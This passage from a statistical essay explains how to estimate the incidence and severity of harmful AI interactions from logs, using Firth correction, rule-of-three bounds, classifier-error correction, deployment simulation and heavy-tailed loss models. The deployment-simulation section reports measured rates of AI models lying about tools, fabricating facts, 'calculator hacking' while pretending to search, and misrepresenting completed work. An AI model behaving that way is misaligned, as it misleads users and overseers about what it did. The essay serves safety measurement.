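| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% |

Firth's correction adds roughly half an event for each coefficient, including the intercept. For a model with 40 coefficients fitted to a log with 590 harmful cases, that is about 20 extra cases, or 3%. With 11 coefficients and 20 harmful cases, the increase would be more than a quarter. Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, show the effect in data on 2,717 joint operations, after which 15 patients, three of them smokers, developed infections. The estimated risk if every patient smoked was 1.71% with maximum likelihood and 2.16% with Firth's correction. The modified versions of the correction, FLIC and FLAC, gave 1.95% and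 1.47%, so the choice between them also matters when there are so few cases.

Ridge regression is another option when there are many covariates. It penalises large coefficients but not the intercept, so the average prediction still equals the observed share.

Šinkovec and colleagues simulated 72 scenarios to compare applying Firth's correction to the original data with collecting more data until a harmful case turns up in every group. Firth's correction was more efficient in all but four scenarios after accounting for the extra observations, which in some scenarios meant almost 12 times as many on average. However, they aimed to estimate a coefficient, and they note that separation may not be a problem for prediction. They also simulated outcomes with a frequency of 10% or 25%, far above the incidence in a harm log.

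### When there are no harmful cases

A record of zero harmful interactions in n does not mean that incidence is zero, but it does rule out high values. If interactions are independent and each has probability π of harm, the probability of seeing no harm in n interactions is (1 − π)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of π at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − π)^n = 0.05

n log(1 − π) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.00

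For small π, log(1 − π) is close to −π, so π ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For the 2,000 harmless creative-writing interactions, the bound is 0.15%, or 15 times the 0.01% incidence for technical questions. Showing that creative writing is no riskier than technical questions would take 30,000 interactions with no harmful ones.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the rule of three to calculate how common an event must be for a sample to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. For 100,000 samples, the true rate must be about 0.003%.

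The same record now gives an estimate of zero, a Firth estimate of 0.025% and an upper bound of 0.15%. Zero is the right entry when an analyst adds up harm over many topics, because adding half a case for each of a hundred topics with no observed harm would add 50 harmful interactions that nobody observed. The upper bound is for deciding whether a topic could still be dangerous. The Firth estimate, which adds half a case, helps when a calculation can't handle a zero, such as a ratio of two rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this purpose, replacing K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K events in N samples.

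The rule of three also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any harm. If they catch only half of the harmful interactions, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Labelling suspicious interactions more often

A reviewer who labels 10,000 interactions at random from the log will find about six harmful ones. A cheap automated score can direct the same effort to where harm is more likely, as long as every interaction keeps some chance of selection and the analyst knows that chance. If interaction i has selection probability qᵢ and label yᵢ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the estimated incidence in a log of N interactions is

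π̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the labelled interactions

A harmful interaction with a selection probability of 1 in 200 counts as 200 if selected and zero otherwise. On average it counts as one, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the score is.

Suppose a score marks 10,000 of the million interactions as suspicious, and these include 560 of the 590 harmful ones. Reviewers label 5,000 of the suspicious interactions (q = 1/2) and 5,000 of the other 990,000 (q = 1/198). They can expect to find about 280 harmful cases among the suspicious interactions. Each counts as two, which gives 560. The other 990,000 interactions contain only 30 harmful cases, so reviewers will find none of them about 86% of the time, and the estimate will be close to 0.056%. When they find one, it counts as 198, and the estimate rises to about 0.076%. The standard error is 14% of the true incidence, compared with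 41% for a random sample of 10,000.

Most of the remaining error comes from the 30 cases that the score missed. If the score had caught only 400 of the 590, the standard error would be 33%, not much better than random sampling. Dropping the unsuspicious interactions would remove this noise but introduce a bias that weighting cannot correct. The same problem applies to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues' screener removed.

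Pinterest has used this method every day for more than a year to measure the share of views that go to posts violating its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to its number of views times a risk score, plus a small amount that keeps low-scoring posts in the running. A language model then labels the sampled posts. With Cⱼ for the views of post j, pⱼ for its probability of selection in a single draw and Yⱼ for its label, the estimate is

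Σ (CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ (Cⱼ/pⱼ)

The system also stores each sampled post's views by country and by part of the site, so one sample provides estimates for each country and each part.

In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone. But finding more violations does not guarantee a more precise estimate. In a simulation with 300,000 posts, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers to see how strongly sampling should favour posts with high scores. Using the score unchanged narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it. Using its fourth power raised the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unchanged score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. A badly outdated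 score widened the interval by 63% and left the bias below 0.3%.

An analyst who already knows which interactions were harmful can use that label to choose which records to sample. This helps when adding a covariate that is expensive to record, such as a human rating of how vulnerable the user seemed. King and Zeng recommend collecting all the events and seldom more than two to five times as many non-events. At the upper end of that range, the sample from the invented log would contain 590 harmful and 2,950 harmless interactions, or 0.35% of the records. The standard error for the topic coefficient would rise only from 0.115 to 0.130.

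With this design, ordinary logistic regression still estimates the other coefficients correctly but makes the intercept too high. King and Zeng correct it by subtracting

log{[(1 − τ)/τ] × [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]}

where τ is the share of harmful cases in the whole log and ȳ their share in the sample. Here the correction is 5.83, the log of 339, because the analyst kept one in 339 harmless interactions. The formula only works when selection within the harmful and harmless groups is random. Taking harmful cases from user complaints and harmless ones from general traffic would break this condition, since people who complain may differ from other users. With a risk score, selection depends on more than the label, so the analyst should weight each record by 1/q instead.

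### When the classifier makes mistakes

In practice a language model assigns most of the labels, and when a harm is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false flags than true ones. For example, a classifier run on the whole log might flag 90% of harmful interactions (its sensitivity, s) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate, f).

| Topic | Harmful | Correct flags | False flags | Real share of flags | Flagged rate | True incidence |
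|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 90 | 81 | 899.9 | 8% | 0.109% | 0.010% |
| Personal advice | 500 | 450 | 99.5 | 82% | 0.550% | 0.500% |
| All | 590 | 531 | 999.4 | 35% | 0.153% | 0.059% |

Only about 35% of the flags are real, and the flagged rate is 2.6 times the true incidence. The damage is concentrated in the safer topic. Measured incidence is 10% too high for personal advice but almost eleven times too high for technical questions, so the ratio between the topics shrinks from 50 to 5. (False flags also distort the average severity, and so the product.)

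If the two error rates are known, the analyst can undo the distortion. The flagged rate p is

p = sπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the whole log, (0.001530 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives the true rate of 0.00059. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models used as judges.

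When harm is rare, p and f are nearly equal, so a small error in f causes a large relative error in their difference. If the false positive rate is really 0.12% but the analyst assumes 0.1%, the flagged rate is 0.173% and the corrected incidence is 0.081%, about 38% too high. For technical questions alone, the corrected incidence is more than three times the true value. If the false positive rate is really 0.08%, the corrected incidence for technical questions is negative. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. If the classifier catches 80% of harm but the analyst assumes 90%, the overall estimate is only 11% too low.

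An error of 0.02 percentage points in f is easy to make. A test on 25,000 harmless interactions would produce about 25 false flags, which gives a standard error of that size. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their validation around the number of harmless items. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels could be mistaken for a real change. In the invented log, f is 65% of the measured rate, so the correction would apply.

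Correcting for a model's classification errors can change an estimated rate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a language model to 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of them, but adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

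The correction fails when the classifier flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service agents that handle transactions, an AI judge found no defects in one batch of conversations. With p = 0, the formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the true rate. The rule of three doesn't give a useful bound either, because 3/(sn) can be arbitrarily large if s might be close to zero. Estimating the true rate in this case requires human labels.

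Even with good estimates of s and f, the analyst has to assume that they hold for the data at hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them for another model requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on both models. If the new model writes in a style that triggers more false flags, it will appear more harmful than it is. The paper also warns that the estimator is unstable when s − f is close to zero, which happens when the judge can barely tell harmful from harmless. It also considers PPI++, an estimator that does not need s or f. PPI++ starts with the rate of harm in a sample labelled by humans, then adjusts it using the difference between how often the judge flags the rest of the data and how often it flags that sample. When harm is rare, the human-labelled sample would have to be very large to contain more than a few harmful cases.

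When there are few flags, it is often simpler for people to check them all. Here they would read about 1,530 interactions and confirm 531 as harmful. Dividing 531 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 590 harmful interactions, which does not depend on the false positive rate.

### Predicting incidence before release

All these methods need a log, which a developer does not have for an unreleased model. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses the previous model's log instead. It takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An AI grader then checks the response for each of 20 unwanted behaviours, such as fabricating facts or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of responses that show a behaviour is its predicted incidence per response. In terms of the logistic model, the method keeps the mix of covariates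 from the old log and replaces the old model's π(x) with the new model's.

After release, researchers can apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the observed rates with the predicted ones. Williams and colleagues did this for models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. It adds that errors in the tail can be "roughly 10x larger".

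The predictions for GPT-5.4 are the best test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. However, they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so the final predictions do not entirely predate it. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses and those for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Simulation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
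| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools, but its estimate for calculator hacking (using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search) was off by a factor of 21. Over all 20 behaviours, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change will do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones those will be. The simulation has a clearer advantage over tests built from prompts that had caused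 trouble before. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate for a forbidden-content category changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in seven.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any gap between those results and real traffic had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

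Using the same grader before and after release can also hide prediction errors. If a grader wrongly flags 5 in 100,000 responses, true rates of 1 and 4 in 100,000 become measured rates of 6 and 9, and a fourfold error looks like a 1.5-fold one. The published accuracy is therefore accuracy at predicting the grader's output, and the true incidence of the rarest behaviours may be harder to predict.

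OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear once on average and not at all 37% of the time. Discovering a new kind of behaviour takes more evidence. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated audit will detect any new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. These requirements turn the rule of three into roughly a rule of twenty, so in 700,000 conversations the audit should find any behaviour more common than 20/700,000, or 1 in 35,000. The assumption about the audit has had little testing, because the researchers knew of only one new misaligned behaviour in this period, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1.

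Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had each of three newer models write the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a behaviour about 64% of the time.

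This average combines ordinary chat with tool use, where the errors were much larger. Sheahan and Carroll analysed five models and found errors about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. About two thirds of their WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so the data contain little that resembles a long task. WildChat is a reasonable substitute for a log when an outsider wants to estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but it is a poor substitute for agent logs.

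### The probability of a harmful answer to one query

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, but a log usually records only one answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate what they call query risk, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query.

They first measured it by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages are shares of requests, not of answers, and even a request with a query risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful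 answer in 10,000 attempts.

Brute force is expensive, so Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by

(probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

The method works on the same principle as weighted sampling from a log. If harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe model, 500 samples from the original would probably contain none. The same number from the unsafe model would contain about 50, with an average weight of around 0.001, and 50 × 0.001/500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. In tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights,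 so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

Query risk becomes incidence only after averaging over the queries that people actually send:

π = Σ (share of traffic for query c) × (query risk of c)

For example, if five users in a million send a query with a 1% risk of a harmful answer, that query contributes 0.05 harmful answers per million interactions. A type of query with a risk of only 0.01% contributes 20 if it makes up a fifth of traffic. A list of dangerous requests doesn't show how common each request is, so query risk on such a list can be high even when incidence is very low.

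Small changes in wording can also change the risk greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. One request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, had an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion with the model Phi-4. The riskiest rephrasing, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, had a risk of 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the smaller figure by brute force, but the range suggests that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when users ask for the same thing in their own words.

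To generalise to new queries, the researchers estimate the risk for a sample of queries and calculate the chance that the riskiest of n new ones exceeds a threshold. If 0.1% of queries have a risk above 1%, the chance that at least one of 5,000 new queries does is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. These forecasts were reliable when the researchers used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the other 70%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) made similar forecasts earlier, using the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer.

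Such a forecast concerns the worst query, while expected harm depends on the average risk across all queries. The rephrased requests also differ from most real traffic because they all ask for something harmful. A developer could estimate incidence more accurately by sampling queries at random from its own log and averaging their risks. This would capture rare answers that a single recorded response misses, but not queries too rare to appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues leave estimates for ordinary traffic to future work.

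## Estimating how bad harm is when it occurs

The severity model uses only the interactions that did harm. In the invented log, these are 590 of the million rows: 500 about personal advice, with a mean severity of 10, and 90 technical ones, with a mean of 2. Health economists do the same with costs. *A two-part model to estimate inpatient, outpatient, prescribing and care home costs* studies patients in Scotland with an irregular heartbeat and estimates the size of costs only from those who had any.

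The precision of a mean severity depends on the number of harmful cases and how widely their scores vary, so collecting more harmless interactions does not improve it. The standard error, as a fraction of the mean, is the standard deviation divided by the mean and by the square root of the number of harmful cases. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 4.5% of the mean for personal advice and 10.5% for technical questions. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the standard errors are 13% and 32%.

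Problems with the labels in the incidence model also affect severity estimates. Suppose reviewers labelled suspicious interactions more often, and found 280 harmful ones that count twice each and one unsuspicious harmful one that counts 198 times. If the 280 average 9 and the single case scores 50, that case raises the weighted mean severity from 9 to 19.7. False flags usually lower the mean. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 531 harmful interactions and 999 harmless ones. If it gave each false flag a score of 1 and scored the real cases correctly, the mean severity would fall from 8.78 to 3.70.

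### Gamma and lognormal models

Severity scores are positive and usually skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. A common choice for such data is a generalized linear model (GLM) with a gamma distribution and a log link, which means that the weighted sum of covariates predicts the logarithm of the mean:

log m(x) = g₀ + g₁x₁ + … + g_K x_K

variance of severity = φ m(x)²

With x = 1 for personal advice, g₀ is log 2, or 0.693, and g₁ is log 5, or 1.609. Converting back gives a mean of 2 when x = 0 and 10 when x = 1. *Estimating Costs Associated with Disease Model States Using Generalized Linear Models* explains that the assumed variance in a GLM is proportional to a power of the mean: 0 for the normal distribution, 1 for the Poisson and 2 for the gamma. A power of 2 makes the standard deviation a fixed multiple of the mean, so the size of each error is measured relative to the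 prediction. An error of 5 on a predicted severity of 10 counts the same as an error of 1 on a predicted severity of 2. In large samples the coefficients are right even if the scores do not follow a gamma distribution, as long as the equation for the mean is correct.

The lognormal model instead takes the logarithm of each score and fits an ordinary linear regression:

log Y = g₀ + g₁x₁ + … + g_K x_K + ε

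where the error ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Every severity is above zero, so there is no need to add 1 first, and the choice of units does no damage. Scoring in hundredths of a point would add log 100 to every value and change only the intercept.

The difficulty comes when converting the predictions back. *Estimating the economic burden of invasive non-typhoidal Salmonella infections* explains that the regression estimates the mean of the logarithm, while an analyst wants the logarithm of the mean. Exponentiating the mean logarithm gives the geometric mean, which *Evaluating the administration costs of biologic drugs* notes is often close to the median. The geometric mean is below the ordinary mean whenever the scores vary, because taking logarithms shrinks large values more than small ones. If the errors are normal, the correct formula is

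m(x) = exp(g₀ + g₁x₁ + … + g_K x_K + σ²/2)

With σ² = 1, leaving out the last term understates the mean by 39%. With σ² = 2, it understates it by 63%.

### Duan's smearing correction

The term σ²/2 is right only for normal errors. Naihua Duan (1983) proposed a correction, called smearing, that uses the observed errors instead. The analyst exponentiates each residual (the logarithm of the score minus its prediction), averages the results and multiplies every exponentiated prediction by that average:

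D = (1/k) Σ exp(residualᵢ), summed over the k harmful interactions

For example, with eight harmful interactions from two topics, a regression of log score on topic predicts each topic's mean log score. Each exponentiated residual is therefore the score divided by its topic's geometric mean.

| Topic | Severities | Geometric mean | Exponentiated residuals | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 6.20 |
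| Technical | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 2.33 |

For personal advice alone, the exponentiated residuals average 1.55, and 4 × 1.55 gives the actual mean of 6.2. The formula that assumes normal residuals would use the sample variance of 1.20, which gives a factor of 1.82 and a mean of 7.3.

When one regression covers both topics, the usual method pools their residuals. D is then 11.25/8, or 1.41, and the predictions are 5.6 for personal advice, which is 9% too low, and 2.8 for technical questions, which is 21% too high. These errors arise because the personal-advice scores are more spread out, and a single factor doesn't account for that. A separate factor for each topic would fix the problem here but would be unreliable in a log with many small groups.

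Ai and Norton (2000) warn that ignoring unequal variance can seriously bias both the estimated mean and the estimated effect of a covariate. Suppose a new version of an AI model leaves the typical severity of harmful interactions unchanged but produces more very mild and very severe ones, so that σ² rises from 1 to 2. The coefficient for the new version is zero, but mean severity rises by 65%. A gamma GLM would capture the increase because it models the mean directly.

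### Choosing between them

Smearing did well in early tests, and the most accurate model in the forecasting comparison by Duan and colleagues used this kind of correction. Later work gives more support to the gamma GLM, especially in small samples. In *Statistical models for the analysis of skewed healthcare cost data*, Malehi, Pourmotahari and Angali (2015) drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes from distributions with a mean of 1, and compared the average prediction with the average cost in the sample.

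| Source of the simulated data | Sample size | Log regression overpredicts by | Gamma GLM overpredicts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ² = 2 | 25 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Lognormal, σ² = 2 | 100 | 3% | 0.1% |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 25 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 100 | 6% | 0.1% |

The log regression overpredicted even when the data were lognormal. The comparison makes the gamma GLM look better than it is, though, because its fitting method almost forces its predictions to match the average of the sample it was fitted to. That makes the GLM nearly unbiased, but an unbiased estimate from 25 skewed observations can still be far from the true value.

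Larger samples do not remove the disagreement if a model has the wrong shape. *Is the choice of the statistical model relevant in the cost estimation* compares models of annual health spending in Piedmont, Italy, including spending on 33,792 people with diabetes. With the same logistic first part, the estimated mean for these people was €3,392 with a normal second part, €3,700 with a gamma and €4,120 with a lognormal. The 95% interval for the lognormal estimate ran only from €4,104 to €4,136, because such intervals are calculated on the assumption that the model's shape is correct. A one-part linear regression with a term for diabetes, which should reproduce the group's actual average, gave €3,349. Compared with that figure, the lognormal estimate was about 23% too high and the gamma estimate about 10% too high.

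For a harm log, the gamma GLM is the better default because it needs no conversion and its coefficients describe the mean. An analyst should still compare its predictions with the observed average in each large group.

### When a few cases dominate

Models with the same mean can give very different estimates of extreme harm. The distributions below all have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

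| Distribution | Probability that a harmful interaction scores above 200 |
|---|---|
| Gamma | 2 in 1 billion |
| Lognormal | 3 in 100,000 |
| Pareto | 2 in 10,000 |

The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law. It starts at a minimum θ, and the probability of exceeding a score y is (θ/y)^α, where the tail index α sets how quickly large scores become rare. A power law's tail is heavy, meaning extreme values contribute a large part of the total.

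When severity has a heavy tail, the estimated mean depends on the largest observation. If one of the 500 personal-advice cases scored 5,000 instead of 10, the topic's mean severity would double from 10 to 20, and that case would account for half of the topic's harm. A gamma GLM with topic as its covariate would also give a mean of 20. In a lognormal model, the case would raise the geometric mean by only about 1%, but the smearing factor would nearly double, so the estimated mean would still roughly double.

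The mean of a power law is infinite when its exponent, α, is 1 or less. Each time severity doubles, the number of cases above that level falls by a factor of 2^α, so each band of severity (10 to 20, 20 to 40 and so on) contributes 2^(1 − α) times as much total harm as the one before. With α = 2, each band adds half as much as the last, so the total approaches a finite limit. With α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and with a smaller α each adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit.

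Such tails are common in records of losses. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) collect estimates of α from many fields, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Estimates for operational losses at banks, such as those from fraud and system failures, ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business, and six were below 1. The cyber estimate is the most relevant here because an AI agent that deletes a database causes much the same kind of loss as an intruder who does.

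No real loss is infinite, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, and any log of losses has a finite average. With an infinite mean, though, that average doesn't settle as data accumulate. With α = 0.65, a log ten times as long would typically have an average severity about 3.5 times as high. Capping severity makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends largely on the cap. With the same α, a cap of 1,000 times the smallest loss gives a mean of 30 times that loss, and a cap of a million times gives 358 times. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that nobody can be sure that a real dataset came from an infinite-mean distribution, even where such a distribution fits best.

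### Modelling the tail separately

A standard approach is to choose a high threshold u, use the ordinary average below it and fit a separate distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed it. The usual choice for these excesses is the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y − u > z | Y > u) = (1 + ξz/β)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter β sets the scale, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is above 0, the tail follows a power law with α = 1/ξ. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes an exponential curve, and when ξ is below 0, severity has a maximum. Chen and Wang cite a theorem that gives a theoretical reason to use this formula. If the distribution of excesses over a threshold settles into a stable form as the threshold rises, that form is the one given by this formula, apart from degenerate cases.

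The mean excess is β/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. Suppose that 560 of the 590 harmful interactions score 50 or less and add up to 2,180, while the other 30 add up to 3,000. Mean severity is then

m = [2,180 + 30 × (50 + β/(1 − ξ))] / 590

If the fit gives β = 25 and ξ = 0.5, the mean excess is 50 and m is 8.78, which equals the plain average. In the table, β stays at 25 and ξ varies.

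| ξ | Mean excess over 50 | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 8.8 |
| 0.7 | 83 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 18.9 |
| 1 or more | Infinite | Infinite |

Thirty observations cannot distinguish these cases. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√30, or 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.04. It contains both a tail that thins out exponentially and one with an infinite mean. (In a real fit β would change along with ξ, which would soften the differences somewhat.)

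A single additional case can move an estimate from one side of the boundary to the other. For scores above a threshold u that follow a Pareto distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate of the tail index is

α̂ = k / Σ log(yᵢ/u)

The Hill estimator, which Chen and Wang describe as a standard method, applies the same idea with the kth-largest score as the threshold. Suppose five interactions score above a threshold u of 10, at 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60. The natural logarithms of the scores divided by 10 add up to 4.17, so α̂ is 1.20, and the implied mean above the threshold, αu/(α − 1), is 60. If a sixth harmful interaction scores 100, the sum rises to 6.47, α̂ falls to 0.93, and the implied mean becomes infinite, although the plain average of the scores rises only from 27 to 40.

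The theorem applies only to high thresholds, so an analyst cannot avoid this by lowering the threshold to include more cases. Chen and Wang's rule of thumb is to use the largest 1% to 5% of observations, or between 6 and 30 of 590 harmful interactions. They recommend plotting the estimate for different values of k and looking for a stretch where it is stable. A popular alternative, a plot of the mean excess against the threshold, does not work when the mean is infinite.

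If the data cannot rule out an infinite mean, it is better to report how often harm exceeds a given level than its mean. With β = 25, the model predicts a score above 1,000 about once in 13 million interactions if ξ = 0.5, and about once in 1.3 million if ξ = 1. Although these rates differ tenfold, both are finite, and a developer can compare them with later traffic.

### Severity levels with few cases or none

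A severity scale with a fixed number of levels always has a finite mean, because the top level has a finite weight. The remaining difficulty is estimating from the log how often top-level incidents occur. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies severity weights to incidents involving autonomous vehicles. It rates 96% of them negligible or minor and only three as substantial, a level with a weight of 10. If substantial incidents occur independently, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same period. The study finds a marginal upward trend in weighted incidents (p = 0.078) and suggests that incidents may be shifting towards higher-impact events, but one substantial incident more or fewer could change that impression.

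The difficulty is greatest for a level with no cases. Suppose the scale in the invented log has a level for catastrophes, with a weight of 1,000,000, and that none occurred in the million interactions. By the rule of three, their incidence could be as high as 3 in a million. Multiplying this bound by the weight gives an expected harm of 3 per interaction, 579 times the 0.00518 from all the observed harm. Counting zero catastrophes instead leaves the total at 0.00518, and counting half a case raises it to about 0.5. Each total depends almost entirely on how the empty level is handled, so none of them measures catastrophic harm.

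Waiting for more data rarely helps. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts AI losses above $50 billion, such as those from AI-assisted bioterrorism, in a separate category. After a billion conversations without such an event, the upper bound on its probability would be 3 in a billion per conversation, or $150 of expected loss per conversation for a $50 billion event. Getting that bound below one cent would take 15 trillion conversations without an event. These figures also assume that conversations are independent. The paper reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect a large share of users at once, which makes a billion uneventful conversations with the same model weaker evidence than a billion independent trials.

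Extrapolating from the tail of observed harm is no more reliable. With the values used above, the generalized Pareto model gives an incidence of 1 in 13 trillion interactions for a score over 1,000,000 if ξ is 0.5, and 1 in 1.3 billion if ξ is 1. The 30 largest scores are compatible with both values of ξ. These scores may also be irrelevant, because a catastrophe could arise through a process unrelated to ordinary bad advice.

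It is more useful to calculate the incidence at which the unobserved level would do as much harm as everything in the log. Here that is 0.00518/1,000,000, or about 1 in 193 million interactions. Experts can then use evidence from outside the log to discuss whether the true incidence might be higher. Splitting the event into steps often helps. Suppose 10 in a million interactions contain a request for help with a weapon, 1% of the answers give real help, and one in 100,000 of those leads to a catastrophe. The incidence would be 1 in a trillion, which adds only 0.000001 to expected harm. The log and tests of the model can inform the first two numbers. The third is a judgment, and the result is proportional to it, so the developer should publish it.

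Any report should list the expected harm from observed levels and the estimate for the unobserved level on separate lines. Trout and colleagues propose a similar separation for insurance. They expect ordinary private markets to offer almost no cover for losses above $50 billion, and suggest catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for AI developers and government support instead.

### The shortage of loss records

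Insurers would normally estimate severity from past claims, but they have very few for AI agents. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, says the most important limitation of work in this area is the lack of a mature, standardised set of insured losses. He proposes borrowing severities from cyber, media, professional and product liability claims, along with the first lawsuits about AI. This is a sensible start, but a severity distribution based on cyber losses may have a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. Zhu also urges insurers to give AI claims their own cause codes from the outset, because later analyses would miss claims filed under general cyber or professional liability.

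Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried to price the risk without claims data. They estimated losses from the agent's actions, the customer's exposed assets and the contract terms, and used 31 public cases to set the dollar scale. On simulated customers, using all this information reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The $569 figure measures agreement with losses generated by the researchers' own rules, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on real losses. In an expert review, 295 of 300 loss labels were accepted unchanged, but Xu and colleagues write that this supports the labels and not the size of the losses. They advise using the results to rank policies, not to set final prices.

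Even a complete set of insurance claims would not measure harm directly. Under a contract with a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $250,000, a loss of $1 million and a loss of $1 billion would both cost the insurer $250,000. Limits keep the insurer's mean payment finite, but they do not cap the loss itself.

The public record gives a rough picture of how incidence and severity are changing. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. They argue that the worst losses grew over the same period. In 2022, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature. Trout and colleagues say these statements had cost the solar company tens of millions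 of dollars in contracts. If incidence fell by 80%, a fivefold rise in mean severity would leave expected harm per use unchanged.

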